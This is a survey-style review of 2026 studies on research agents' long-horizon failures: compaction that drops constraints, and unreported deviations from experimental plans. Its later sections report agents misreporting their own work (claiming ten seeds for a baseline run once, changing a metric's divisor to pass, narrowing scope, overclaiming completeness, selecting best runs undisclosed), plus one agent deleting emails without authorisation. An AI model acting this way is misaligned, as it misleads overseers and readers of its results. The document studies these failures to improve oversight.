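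Even if the gap is real, Kimi may be worse at the technical work that the added checks examine, rather than at integration. Implementing a published loss function correctly would be hard even if the request spelled out every detail. One test would be to list the inherited requirements in the request and run both models again. If the gap closed, Kimi's problem would be recognizing which earlier decisions applied, and if it remained, the problem would be carrying them out. Lin and colleagues did not run this comparison or vary the history and the folder separately.

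The scores also depend on the judge. Lin and colleagues had two other models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, judge 9,874 of the same items. The two judges agreed on 92.8% of them. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, DeepSeek marked as failed an item that Qwen passed. Since one failed item fails a whole task, a stricter judge could lower strict success considerably. The ranking of the tested models on item success varied less between judges, and GPT-6.1-Sol came first under all three on the 20 tasks that allowed a comparison. Lin and colleagues have not yet compared the verdicts with independent human judgments.

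### The same request in a messier folder

An experimenter can also keep the request and the checks fixed and change only the state of the project. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *DuMateBench* with 200 tasks from users' sessions on DuMate, an agent platform. Most of the tasks combine several kinds of work, such as writing, coding, editing documents and searching the web. They restored the files that existed before each request, as in ARE-bench, but rewrote the request as a self-contained instruction, so the agent doesn't have to work out which parts of an earlier conversation still apply.

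The agents had 30 minutes per task and had to cope with missing software and intermittent network failures. A language model's rating of the output counts for 70% of the score, and the share of automatic checks passed counts for the other 30%. There are 1,257 of these checks across all tasks. Niu and colleagues tested five agent harnesses with four models each, and the scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.85. Both parts of the score give partial credit, so 0.85 is more comparable to ARE-bench's item success than to its strict success. About 93% of the automatic checks test whether a file exists, has a valid format or contains required content. An agent could pass most of these even if it departed from an earlier decision about method.

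In the experiment on messy folders, Niu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in all five harnesses. They added old versions, duplicates and files with conflicting values to the folders, but left the necessary inputs intact.

| Harness | Score in the original folder | Score with the most clutter |
|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 0.855 | 0.838 |
| Hermes | 0.818 | 0.617 |
| Claude Code | 0.814 | 0.629 |
| OpenCode | 0.798 | 0.694 |
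| OpenClaw | 0.582 | 0.487 |

Hermes and Claude Code started slightly ahead of OpenCode and finished well behind it. All of them used the same model, so how well an agent finds the right file among wrong ones seems to depend partly on the harness. DuMate's small loss needs independent confirmation, because the sessions came from its own platform and several of the benchmark's authors also wrote a paper presenting a DuMate system.

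Niu and colleagues also examined 50 incomplete runs each from DuMate and Claude Code. They attributed 7 of DuMate's failures and 18 of Claude Code's mainly to misunderstanding the requirements or the context. Most of the others came from unfinished work, faulty implementation or problems with the software environment.

### Decisions that keep changing

Both of these benchmarks test one request at a time. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on long data analyses in which the decisions change along the way. It has 68 tasks built from notebooks on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Each task has about 33 requests, for a total of 2,225, and every request has a reference answer. The agent works in the same notebook throughout and can see the earlier conversation.

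A user might first define highly active customers as those with at least 10 sessions. Later requests could raise the cutoff to 20 for the rest of the analysis, try 5 for a single answer, or return to the original definition. On average, the oldest information a request depends on is 11.3 turns back. Xu and colleagues removed some reminders of earlier definitions, but only where the answer could still be worked out.

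Of the five models tested, all from the first half of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 48.5% of answers correct, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst, with 32.0%. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. Accuracy was highest on requests that set up something new and lowest on those that went back to an earlier version.

The decline could mean that agents handle decisions less well as they accumulate, but accumulated mistakes could also contribute. Xu and colleagues used Codex to classify 3,207 wrong answers and counted 52% to 69% of each model's errors as long-horizon. The largest group was cascade errors, in which the agent handled the current request correctly but relied on an earlier wrong result. That result could have come from an ordinary coding mistake, so the long-horizon share overstates how often agents mishandled a decision. The labels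 are also imperfect. Human annotators who had not seen them agreed with them in 81.5% of 200 cases.

A small comparison in ARE-bench also suggests that inherited mistakes matter more than the number of decisions. Lin and colleagues divided ten sessions into five segments each and tested GLM-5.3 on tasks from the middle three. Item success was 95.9% in the earliest of the three, 91.6% in the next and 97.7% in the latest, so it was highest where the most decisions had accumulated. The agents began with a restored folder and a prepared summary instead of their own earlier errors. With only ten tasks per segment, the comparison can't settle the matter.

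Xu and colleagues tried to clear inherited errors by wiping the notebook's stored variables once during a task but keeping the conversation. Accuracy on later requests rose slightly in tasks where the agent had done poorly or moderately without the reset, and fell substantially where it had done well. They concluded that a reset removes corrupted results in some tasks and useful ones in others. That is plausible, but part of the pattern could be chance, because they grouped tasks by the same scores they used as the baseline. A task with an unusually low score in one run will tend to score higher in the next, with or without a reset.

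### Remembering a decision and applying it

An agent may use the wrong cutoff because it has lost the right one, or because it still has it but fails to use it. In LongDS-Bench, Xu and colleagues found fewer memory failures than cases where the agent selected, updated or restored the wrong version of the analysis, which suggests that applying decisions was harder than remembering them. However, their memory category includes failing to use relevant history as well as failing to recall it, and the two can produce identical answers. For example, an agent that keeps the 20-session cutoff after the user asks to return to the original may have lost the original cutoff of 10, or may have misunderstood which definition the user meant.

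More direct evidence comes from software engineering. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 runs in which memory systems supplied notes to agents that were fixing bugs. An AI judge traced what the agents did with each note. Depending on the system, the agents left between 51% and 80% of the relevant notes unused, and success rates stayed within 0.4 percentage points of those without memory. In two of the three systems, however, most deliveries repeated something the agent could already see, so not every unused note was a missed opportunity.

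Applying a remembered decision can also be a mistake, if someone has since withdrawn it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested agents that inherited a memory and could look up only two records before deciding. When the memory stated a constraint, the agents asked for the record behind it in 20.1% of first responses, compared with 66.9% when the same memory left the constraint out. When a newer record had replaced the constraint, agents that chose their own lookups followed the current record 34 times out of 150. When the experimenters made them check the critical record, with the same limit of two, they followed the current record 145 times out of 150. The agents could apply the current decision once they had seen it, but they rarely checked whether the inherited one was still in force.

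A decision can also be current but not apply to the case at hand. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents use memories about people, describes agents applying one user's preferences to a decision that affects a whole group. The agents usually retrieved a relevant memory but misjudged what it should influence.

ARE-bench gives agents a summary of the earlier requests still in force, so its scores mostly reflect how well they apply decisions and interpret the project's files, rather than how well they remember. Agents may still forget, because a run can add a lot of text after the short instruction. GPT-6.1-Sol's largest single input averaged about 143,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). An experimenter could distinguish forgetting a decision from failing to apply it by stopping the agent just before it changes the code and asking it to list the decisions that the change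 must respect. If the agent lists them correctly and then breaks one, it has failed to apply that decision. If it omits a decision, it may have forgotten it or not realized that it was relevant, and asking about that decision directly would help to tell which. In ordinary use, the agent or its harness also has to write the summary that ARE-bench provides, and may leave out decisions.

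## How long contexts and summaries lose the state of a project

A long history can make an agent overlook an earlier decision or lose it altogether. For example, a project may have a rule that every condition gets the same number of training steps. That rule may be in the context window, 80,000 tokens back, and still have no effect on the command the agent writes. If compaction has replaced the history with a summary, the summary may omit the rule. A better summary would help only in the second case.

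### Decisions that are still in the window

Early studies found that models use some parts of their input better than others. Liu and colleagues (2024), cited in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), asked models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 questions about sets of documents. Accuracy was highest when the relevant passage came at the beginning or end, and fell by more than 30% when it came in the middle.

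Longer inputs can also make models less accurate. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy on the longer inputs. Three Llama models lost more than 25 points, and one model lost nothing. *FronTalk* (2026), a test in which models build websites over many turns of conversation, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled long contexts fairly well but still forgot across turns.

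These results mostly concern models from 2025 or earlier. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, provide indirect evidence for somewhat newer ones. They varied when the harness compacted the history, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, on three kinds of task: reproducing machine learning papers, rebuilding command-line programs and training small language models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every setting. If long histories by themselves weakened these agents, later compaction should have lowered their scores, unless the benefit of compacting less often cancelled the harm. The experiment could also have missed a small effect, because it used only three papers and two programs, with two runs of each per setting, and the results on training models were too variable to interpret.

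### How compaction works

After each turn, the harness checks whether the number of tokens in use has reached a threshold, usually 90–95% of the context window. If it has, a model, normally the one doing the task, summarizes the work so far. Min and Chen (2026) print the prompt that OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, uses for this in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*. The prompt specifies five sections: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, pending user requests, and exact identifiers such as file paths.

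The harness then builds a new context around the summary, and harnesses differ in what else they include. Min and Chen's set-up keeps the first message (which contains the task) and the latest action and its result word for word, and replaces everything in between with the summary. Salle and colleagues' set-up replaces the task prompt as well, so a rule that appears only in that prompt is lost unless the summary repeats it.

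The agent continues from the new context. At the next compaction, the model summarizes the previous summary and the turns since then, without the history that the previous summary replaced. OpenClaw checks each summary only for the required headings, the identifiers and the current request, so an incorrectly summarized rule under the right heading would pass.

Suppose the harness compacts the history of the duplicate-image project while the fifteen training runs are in progress. The summary can damage the research state in several ways:

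| Error | In the history | In the summary | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The test set opens only after all fifteen runs | Nothing about when to open the test set | Checks progress on the test set after five runs |
| Distortion | Keep one image from each group of near-duplicates | Remove all near-duplicate images | Rebuilds a damaged image list and deletes whole groups |
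| A guess recorded as fact | One cleaned run scored low, perhaps because it restarted from an old saved model | That run is invalid because it restarted from an old saved model | Leaves the run out, which raises the average for the cleaned condition |

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows similar errors in real runs. One search agent had three candidate answers, and the summary omitted the correct one. A coding agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another, but the summary's instruction was to remove them everywhere. Omission accounted for about 90% of the failures across the search and coding tasks in the study.

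Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) point out in *Beyond Compaction* that an agent that has only the summary cannot detect these errors by rereading it. They propose evicting old parts of the history instead of rewriting it. This would avoid distorting the parts that remain, but the agent could still need something the harness has evicted.

### How losses accumulate

If each compaction independently keeps a constraint with probability 0.95, the constraint survives ten compactions with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A project with five such constraints would keep all of them only about 8% of the time. The GPT models in Salle and colleagues' study averaged more than ten compactions, with 15 to 28 per run at the lowest threshold.

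Salle and colleagues also measured the loss of rules. The programming tasks came with three: don't copy the reference program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. This implies a survival rate of about two thirds for the first compaction and about 93% for each of the next nine, so 0.95 is roughly right for later compactions but much too high for the first. These averages combine models that differ greatly in how much they drop, and runs that reach ten compactions may differ from those that stop after one.

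The benchmark score would not reflect this loss, because the score depends on whether the program behaves correctly, and an agent can build a working program after forgetting that it must not use the internet. In recorded sessions with real users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In the duplicate project, compaction is therefore more likely to keep "train the classifier under three conditions" than "don't open the test set yet".

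Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found even heavier losses in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They inserted constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept an average of 17% of the constraints. Some of these histories joined more than a hundred unrelated chats, so a summarizer might reasonably have dropped an early instruction as out of date. But losses were also heavy in unbroken coding histories, where the constraints came from the original task description and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

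### Successful runs stopped midway

A missing detail matters only if the agent needs it later. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether an agent could still finish its task after compaction. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs: 79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks. For each task, they stopped one of these runs after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions. One of twelve models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length.

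Whichever model wrote the summary, the original agent resumed the task with the task instruction, the summary and the files as they stood at the cut. It could take at most as many actions as the successful run took after the cut. The agent continued from each summary three times.

On average, 56.7% of the continuations succeeded. The success rate was highest with summaries by Claude Opus 5, at 68.5%, and lowest with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, at 46.0%. The shortfall from 100% overstates the harm from compaction. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time would pass all three screening runs about half the time, so some of the selected tasks would fail on another attempt anyway. The limit on actions was also strict, and more than 90% of the failed continuations ran out of actions. Even an agent with its full history might sometimes need more actions than one successful run took. The 22.5-point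 difference between the best and worst summarizers is better evidence that summaries matter, because the agent, tasks and limits were the same for both.

The effect of a summary also depended on where the agent's progress was stored. Chen and colleagues ran some continuations without any history or summary, and for coding tasks they also tried resetting the files. The table shows the percentage of continuations that succeeded, with summary results averaged over the twelve models.

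| What the agent had when it resumed | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: original files only | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Coding: files from the cut | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding: files from the cut and a summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Search: no summary | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search: a summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |

When its history was removed at the latest point tested, a coding agent succeeded 71.9% of the time, because its edits were already in the files. In web searches, the history was the only record of the candidates the agent had found and ruled out. A summary restored some of that information and raised success by 26 to 27 points at every stage, but success still fell as the searches got longer.

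A machine learning project has both kinds of progress. The duplicate project's image lists and training script are on disk, so an agent can recover them if it knows where to look. The conversation may be the only record of why the agent distrusts one of the runs and of the fact that the script has never been tested with the final validation lists. The coding results suggest that losing such details would do less harm than losing the files. But the coding agents only had to make a program pass its tests, and the duplicate project has no test that would reveal that the agent had distrusted the wrong run.

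Chen and colleagues also used a model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to list what each continuation needed to know and check the list against the summary. The summaries kept 69.1% of these items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. Among failed continuations, repeating completed work was 18 percentage points more common when the summary had omitted something important. The summary had turned a guess into a conclusion in 56.7% of the runs that failed early, compared with 46.0% of the much larger number that ran out of actions. However, these comparisons cover only failures. With about 28 items per task, a typical summary lost or distorted eight or nine, so many successful continuations must have had faulty summaries too.

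### Checking a summary before using it

Some errors in summaries come from the prompt that requests the summary. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 asked for decisions or next steps, so the summarizer has to plan as well as record. They call a summary entry unsupported if it has no basis in a tool's output or the previous summary. In summaries from OpenClaw, their automatic judge classed 3.4% of exact identifiers as unsupported, compared with 21.0% of decisions and 67.7% of open to-dos. The true shares are probably lower, because the judge errs towards calling entries unsupported.

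The researchers then traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out an entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the tools' output and 3 contradicted it. One user had asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as an instruction to leave out meditation, so the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no".

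Their remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, splits the summary into entries and, for each entry, retrieves passages from the tools' output that might support it. A separate model estimates the probability that the entry has a source in those passages or in the previous summary. The system deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. Min and Chen tested it on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, and OfficeBench, which covers office work. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs.

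| Tasks and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

Pruning recovered a good part of the loss on AppWorld. The difference in the last row is only two tasks, and average accuracy there fell by a point. Min and Chen also forced compaction at 4,096 tokens on AppWorld and 2,048 on OfficeBench, far below these models' context limits.

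Entries without a source were correct almost as often as those with one, 90.6% compared with 92.2%, so most of what pruning deletes is probably true. Deleting it does little harm in these tests because the original instruction stays in the context, where the agent can read it. In the habit-log task, the agent did so and succeeded in all three runs. In a research project, however, the agent makes many decisions that no instruction specifies. If it chose the threshold for near-duplicates itself and never saved it to a file that it later read, the threshold has no source under this test. Pruning could then delete it, even though the analysis depends on it.

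*Slipstream* checks the summary against what the agent does next. While one model writes the summary, the agent continues with its full history for a few more steps. It doesn't see the summary during these steps, so errors in the summary can't influence them. A judge then checks whether the summary supports the same plan and contains the facts the agent used. If not, the system repairs the summary before the agent starts to rely on it.

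With two fairly small models, this raised success rates in all twelve settings tested, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Running the summarizer in parallel without the judge did not produce this gain, so the check seems to help. The check covers only about two steps in web searches and four in coding, which was enough to catch most errors in these tasks because at least 88% first appeared within three steps. But in the duplicate project, the agent needs the number of images removed from each class when it analyses the results, perhaps hundreds of steps after data preparation. If a summary dropped those numbers, the next few steps would look normal and the check would probably miss the loss.

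### Whether larger windows solve the problem

A larger context window postpones compaction, and a project that fits within the window never needs it. In Salle and colleagues' study, later compaction helped one model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window. It scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when the harness compacted at 260,000 or later. Later compaction did not measurably improve the scores of the two models with million-token windows.

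But the first compaction alone removed about a third of the rules, and even at the highest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex and the two larger-window models still compacted between 0.7 and 2 times per run on average. Waiting longer to compact also gives the summarizer more to compress. In one set of histories, Wang and colleagues found that the best methods kept about 90% of constraints at 10,000 tokens and fewer as the history grew, while the summaries stayed nearly the same length. Compacting early and often doesn't clearly avoid the loss, since ten compactions that each kept 90% of the constraints would leave only about 35% of them.

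Even if an agent's context window never filled up, the agent would still have trouble using the information in it, and none of that information would carry over to a new session.

### A limit of memory or a failure of integration

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes how much text a model can read at once from whether the whole system retains information over time. A small context window forces the harness to discard text but does not determine which text. The three rules in the programming tasks would fit in a few lines of any summary. Likewise, the summarizers in *CompAct-Bench* all had the same target length, so the gap between the best and the worst came mainly from what they kept and how accurately they recorded it. Choosing well what to keep requires anticipating what later stages will need, which is a large part of integration.

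Chen, Chen and colleagues call compaction a distinct capability, but models that are better at everything would also write better summaries. The twelve models ranked fairly similarly on search and coding (correlation 0.62) but less so on coding and office work (0.26), though with so few models the lower figure could easily be chance. The harness can also cause constraints to be lost on its own. If it discards the task prompt, even a capable agent depends on one summary to preserve every constraint. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of constraints by extracting them in a separate step and attaching them to the summary.

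Another of their experiments helps to distinguish between an agent losing a constraint and ignoring it. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, had to suggest emails for deletion but not delete any until the user told it to. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the summaries kept the constraint. The agent broke it in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75.

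When Wang and colleagues repeated the constraint in the message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so more than half of the violations seem to have come from the missing constraint. In the other 13 sessions, the agent deleted emails even though the constraint was in its context. The summary may have contributed to these deletions. In one session, it had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, which contradicts the instruction to wait.

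Giving the agent access to the lost text may not be enough either. Salle and colleagues saved the entire history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. GPT-5.3-Codex had the most to gain, since early compaction had cut its score on reproducing papers to 0.38. With the file available, it scored about 0.24. That result comes from a handful of runs, so the file may not have hurt, but there is no sign that it helped. To use such a file, an agent first has to suspect that its summary is missing something.

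## Departures from the experimental plan that go unreported

An agent may depart from a plan it still has in memory because a job crashed or would have taken too long. The departure may be harmless if the report mentions it. If the report describes the original plan instead, readers will interpret the results as though the agent had followed it.

### Justified and unreported deviations

A deviation is a difference between the agreed plan and the work done that could change what the results mean, such as dropping a baseline. Saving files to another folder doesn't count. A deviation is justified if the reason for it doesn't depend on how the results came out and the conclusions still follow from the work done. It is unreported if the agent's report doesn't disclose it.

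Scientists made a similar distinction when they helped write the rules for *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of open research problems. For one problem, the first draft banned most changes to a network's architecture. The final rules allow such changes if the agent discloses and justifies them, tests their effect separately, and compares methods under equal computing budgets.

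A justified change can still be misreported. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 ran a baseline once instead of the required ten times, because that baseline gives the same result every time. A later count of the files showed one run for the baseline and ten for each of the other main methods, but the agent then wrote in its log that every main method had ten seeds.

Five kinds of change are common enough to list. The examples come from the project on near-duplicate images.

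| What changes | Example | What a reader would wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer seeds or baselines | The random control gets two seeds instead of five | The comparison with the control is more certain than it is |
| Smaller dataset | The agent searches only half of the training images for near-duplicates | Cleaning covered the whole training set |
| Substituted method | The agent removes only exact copies, because the hashing code kept failing | The result applies to near-duplicates |
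| Changed metric | Validation accuracy replaces accuracy on the final test set | The gain appeared on images that played no part in choosing the model |
| Criterion revised after the results | Cleaning counts as a success if it beats the baseline, even if it doesn't beat the control | The agent set this standard in advance |

A change of metric can be as small as a different divisor. In another run in *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 4.8 had to reproduce nine frequencies of a quantum model with a relative error of at most 5% on each. It divided each error by the largest frequency instead of the corresponding one. The largest error was then 1.73%, and the agent accepted this as well under the limit. One of its values was 0.234 where the exact frequency is 0.25, an error of 6.4% by the usual calculation.

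In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three research systems test claims from 16 papers about the internal workings of AI models. One experiment involved steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activations. The experiment required finding that direction with Recursive Feature Machines, which repeatedly fit a predictor and give more weight to the features the predictor is most sensitive to. Claude Code instead used Contrastive Activation Addition, which takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of examples.

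Both methods produce a direction to add, so the rest of the code and the results table could look the same. But a result from one method does not confirm a claim about the other. The researchers' own system used the required method, perhaps because it came with a library of working code for 32 methods. They don't say whether Claude Code disclosed the substitution, so the deviation is clear but may not have gone unreported.

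### How an obstacle leads to a false report

An agent can write a false report without deciding to mislead anyone. Suppose that in the duplicate-image project the baseline and cleaned runs finish, but the five random-control jobs keep running out of memory. The agent gets two of them to finish and moves on to the analysis, intending to rerun the other three later. It mentions this only in the conversation.

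The harness then compacts the history into a summary that correctly lists all three conditions as having results. The analysis script averages whatever result files it finds for each condition. The agent writes the methods section from the original plan, which is the clearest description of the experiment in the folder, so the report states that each condition used five seeds.

Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the runs are independent. With five seeds in each condition, the standard error of the difference between the cleaned and control averages is 0.3 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.19 points. With five seeds in one condition and two in the other, it is 0.3 × √(1/5 + 1/2), or 0.25 points. A reader who assumes five seeds in each condition would take a difference of 0.4 points to be 2.1 standard errors, when it is 1.6.

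The agent could have avoided the error by having the analysis script print the number of runs behind each average, or by writing the methods section from the result files instead of the plan. A completeness check would also have helped, but only if it started from the original plan. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch script included only one size. Claude then built its completeness check from that script's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though Claude had never scheduled four of the planned experiments.

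Successive changes to a plan can alter its goal, which is called goal drift. In a materials-science problem, Claude Opus 4.8 had to show that a new formula for the forces between atoms improved simulations of atomic collisions. It found its first batch of 48 simulations too slow and cut the number of repeats from six to four. Later it decided it could run only 25 to 30 simulations in total. Finally it planned a small test with two runs per formula, by then relying on a theoretical argument for stability instead of a measured improvement. Each plan was only modestly smaller than the one before, but the last no longer tested what the scientist had asked for.

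### Scope reduction in *Into the Unknown*

Each agent in *Into the Unknown* receives a scientific paper with its code and data, and must write a follow-up paper in a direction that one of the original authors proposed. The instructions state the conditions the follow-up must meet. There is no time limit, and the experimenters restart an agent up to five times if it stops before it judges its work complete. Nine agents attempted 15 problems each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions.

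The integrity check failed 114 of them. In 90, the paper did not match the code, and in 68 it claimed work that the agent had not completed. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, with only 4 failures out of 15. It may have favoured its own work, although that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

To find out what had gone wrong, Lee and colleagues audited 64 runs for behaviours they had defined in advance. One was self-directed scope reduction, in which an agent, without authorization, replaces required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective. Another was lenient self-verification, in which an agent treats a limited check as proof that the work meets a broader requirement, or accepts a result despite evidence against it. Claude Opus 5 proposed possible episodes, and three of the researchers then judged whether each behaviour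 occurred in each run. They initially agreed on 156 of the 192 cases and settled the rest by discussion.

They found scope reduction in 21 runs and lenient self-verification in 58. Counting their published labels by agent gives:

| Agent | Runs audited | Scope reduction | Lenient self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
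| GPT-5.6-Sol | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The three open-weight models at the bottom of the table reduced the scope in 12 of 17 runs, while the others did so in 9 of 47. How often agents reduced the scope also depended on the problem. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each did so only once, both times on the same image-processing problem, where five of the six audited agents reduced the scope. The table leaves out Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the three agents that ever passed the integrity check, so the rates may be too high for the newest models.

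These figures don't measure how often agents deviate from the plan without reporting it, because the scope-reduction label applies whether or not the agent disclosed the change. In a quantum-computing problem, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped some computationally demanding runs, reasoning that they would match existing ones, and recorded this in its log. The label also misses some undisclosed changes, such as the four experiments missing from Claude Fable 5's schedule, which Lee and colleagues classed as lenient self-verification.

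They did the same with a run in which Claude Fable 5 changed its criteria during the project but kept calling them pre-stated. Claude Opus 4.8 handled a similar change more openly in a plasma-physics problem. Its declared test failed at two of four points, so it switched to another comparison, which three of the four points passed. It reported the failure in the paper, so readers could judge whether the replacement was reasonable.

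### How often agents disclose unfinished work

A disclosure rate is the share of incomplete runs whose reports disclose that something was left undone. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to measuring this for review tasks in which agents had to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading, because they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. At most, then, 4% to 41% disclosed the gap honestly. An unread file is easier to detect than a changed loss function, so these rates may not carry over to research projects.

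*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined final reports from agents that had broken a rule during office-style work. Across 99 reports from five of the models that broke rules most often, agents falsely said they had complied in 44, described what they had done without calling it a violation in 35, disclosed the violation in 18, and left it out in only 2. Six models that broke rules less often each disclosed the violation in most of their runs, though some had very few runs to judge.

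The 35 neutral descriptions matter for research because a methods section could accurately state that the loss uses squared distance without mentioning that the plan called for plain distance, as in the CylindFormer repair. Only a reader who had the plan could notice the change, and even they might miss it. In interviews for *Atlas* (2026), a tool for examining long agent runs, all 12 participants had difficulty reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One had confirmed that the agent followed the plan and only later found an error in the implementation that affected the result.

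*RIDAR* (2026) used language models to search the records of research agents for breaches of research integrity. It found an average of 17.6 breaches per run in end-to-end research and 7.2 in machine learning competitions. Most of the breaches concerned reporting. End-to-end projects produce longer reports, with more statements that could be wrong, so the higher count does not show that individual statements are less reliable.

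### Four possible causes

An agent may fail to report a departure because it has forgotten the plan, or forgotten that it departed from it. This is consistent with the schedule that had four missing experiments, since the agent kept trusting a check that could not reveal them. Forgetting explains the omission less well when the facts are still available to the agent. Many of the false claims of a complete review contradicted text in the agent's own context window, and Claude Opus 4.8 had seen the count showing that its baseline had been run only once.

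A limited budget can explain why an agent cuts work, but the agent may have assumed the limit. In the materials-science problem, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that it had "budget for only ~25-30 cascades total", although the benchmark set no time limit. A limited budget also doesn't explain why an agent fails to report the change, because reporting it takes one sentence.

Training could explain why these departures go unreported. If graders during training see only the final report, a report that seems complete may score higher than one that admits a gap. A model could then learn to write reports that seem complete without representing the gap at all. This explanation is plausible but untested here, because none of these studies compares training methods.

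Misreporting is deliberate only if the agent knows what it did and omits or misstates it in order to mislead. The most suggestive evidence of this comes from InnovationEval, a test described in *Beyond fabrication* (2026). Agents launched many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they knew they were selecting results this way, but that does not prove they meant to mislead. An agent may know that it picked the best run and not recognize that readers need to be told.

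The causes can also combine, since training could produce both deliberate misreporting and careless reporting. An experimenter could separate them by giving agents the same project with a planted obstacle, such as a job that always fails, and varying one factor at a time.

| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Show the agent the plan and the list of completed runs just before it writes | It discloses far more of its changes |
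| Limited budget | Give it more time and tell it how much remains | It makes fewer changes, but discloses no larger a share of them |
| Training that rewards apparent completion | Train two copies of a model, one with graders that compare reports with the logs | Only the copy whose graders check the logs discloses more |
| Deliberate misreporting | Make disclosure costly in some runs, and ask separately what changed | It can name the change in every run but leaves it out of the report when disclosure is costly |

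Of the reasons an agent might not report a change to its plan, only forgetting is clearly a failure to carry research state between stages. If an agent can list its changes when asked but omits them from the report, a better memory won't help. In *RIDAR*, runs in which a monitor intervened ended with fewer breaches, which suggests that some breaches can be corrected. But the model that did the monitoring also helped count the remaining breaches, so the count could leave out the kinds that model tends to miss.

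### Binding the work to a registered plan

Outside reviewers can't find every deviation from the plan by reading the finished work, however carefully they read. Waks and Glocker (2026) give a simple argument for this in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*. Suppose one plan requires a certain result, another makes it optional, and the agent's files don't contain it. The files are identical under both plans, so a reviewer who sees only the files can't tell whether the agent broke its plan.

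They propose a study contract, a structured plan that a person approves before the experiments start. It records the question, data, conditions, metrics, decision rules, every expected run, and the evidence each claim will need. It also states which changes the agent may make without asking. Software then generates the run configurations from the approved version and computes a digest of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. A file edited after approval no longer matches its digest.

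In the duplicate-image project, the contract would list fifteen runs, and the experiment's record would have to account for all of them, including the three that crashed. A retry would count as another attempt at the same run. The report could still use the two control seeds, but describing them as five would contradict the record. The agent could adapt within the agreed rules, for example by rerunning a crashed job, but to drop the control it would have to request an amendment or label the result exploratory.

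Waks and Glocker tried the idea on eight pairs of small study packages they wrote themselves, each with a sound version and one with a planted fault. A program with access to the approved plan caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Eighteen language-model judges, given the packages but not the full requirements, flagged the faulty version in 104 of 144 cases. At least 16 judges caught each fault that left a contradiction in the files, but only two caught a missing description of how the data were split, and only one a missing metric file.

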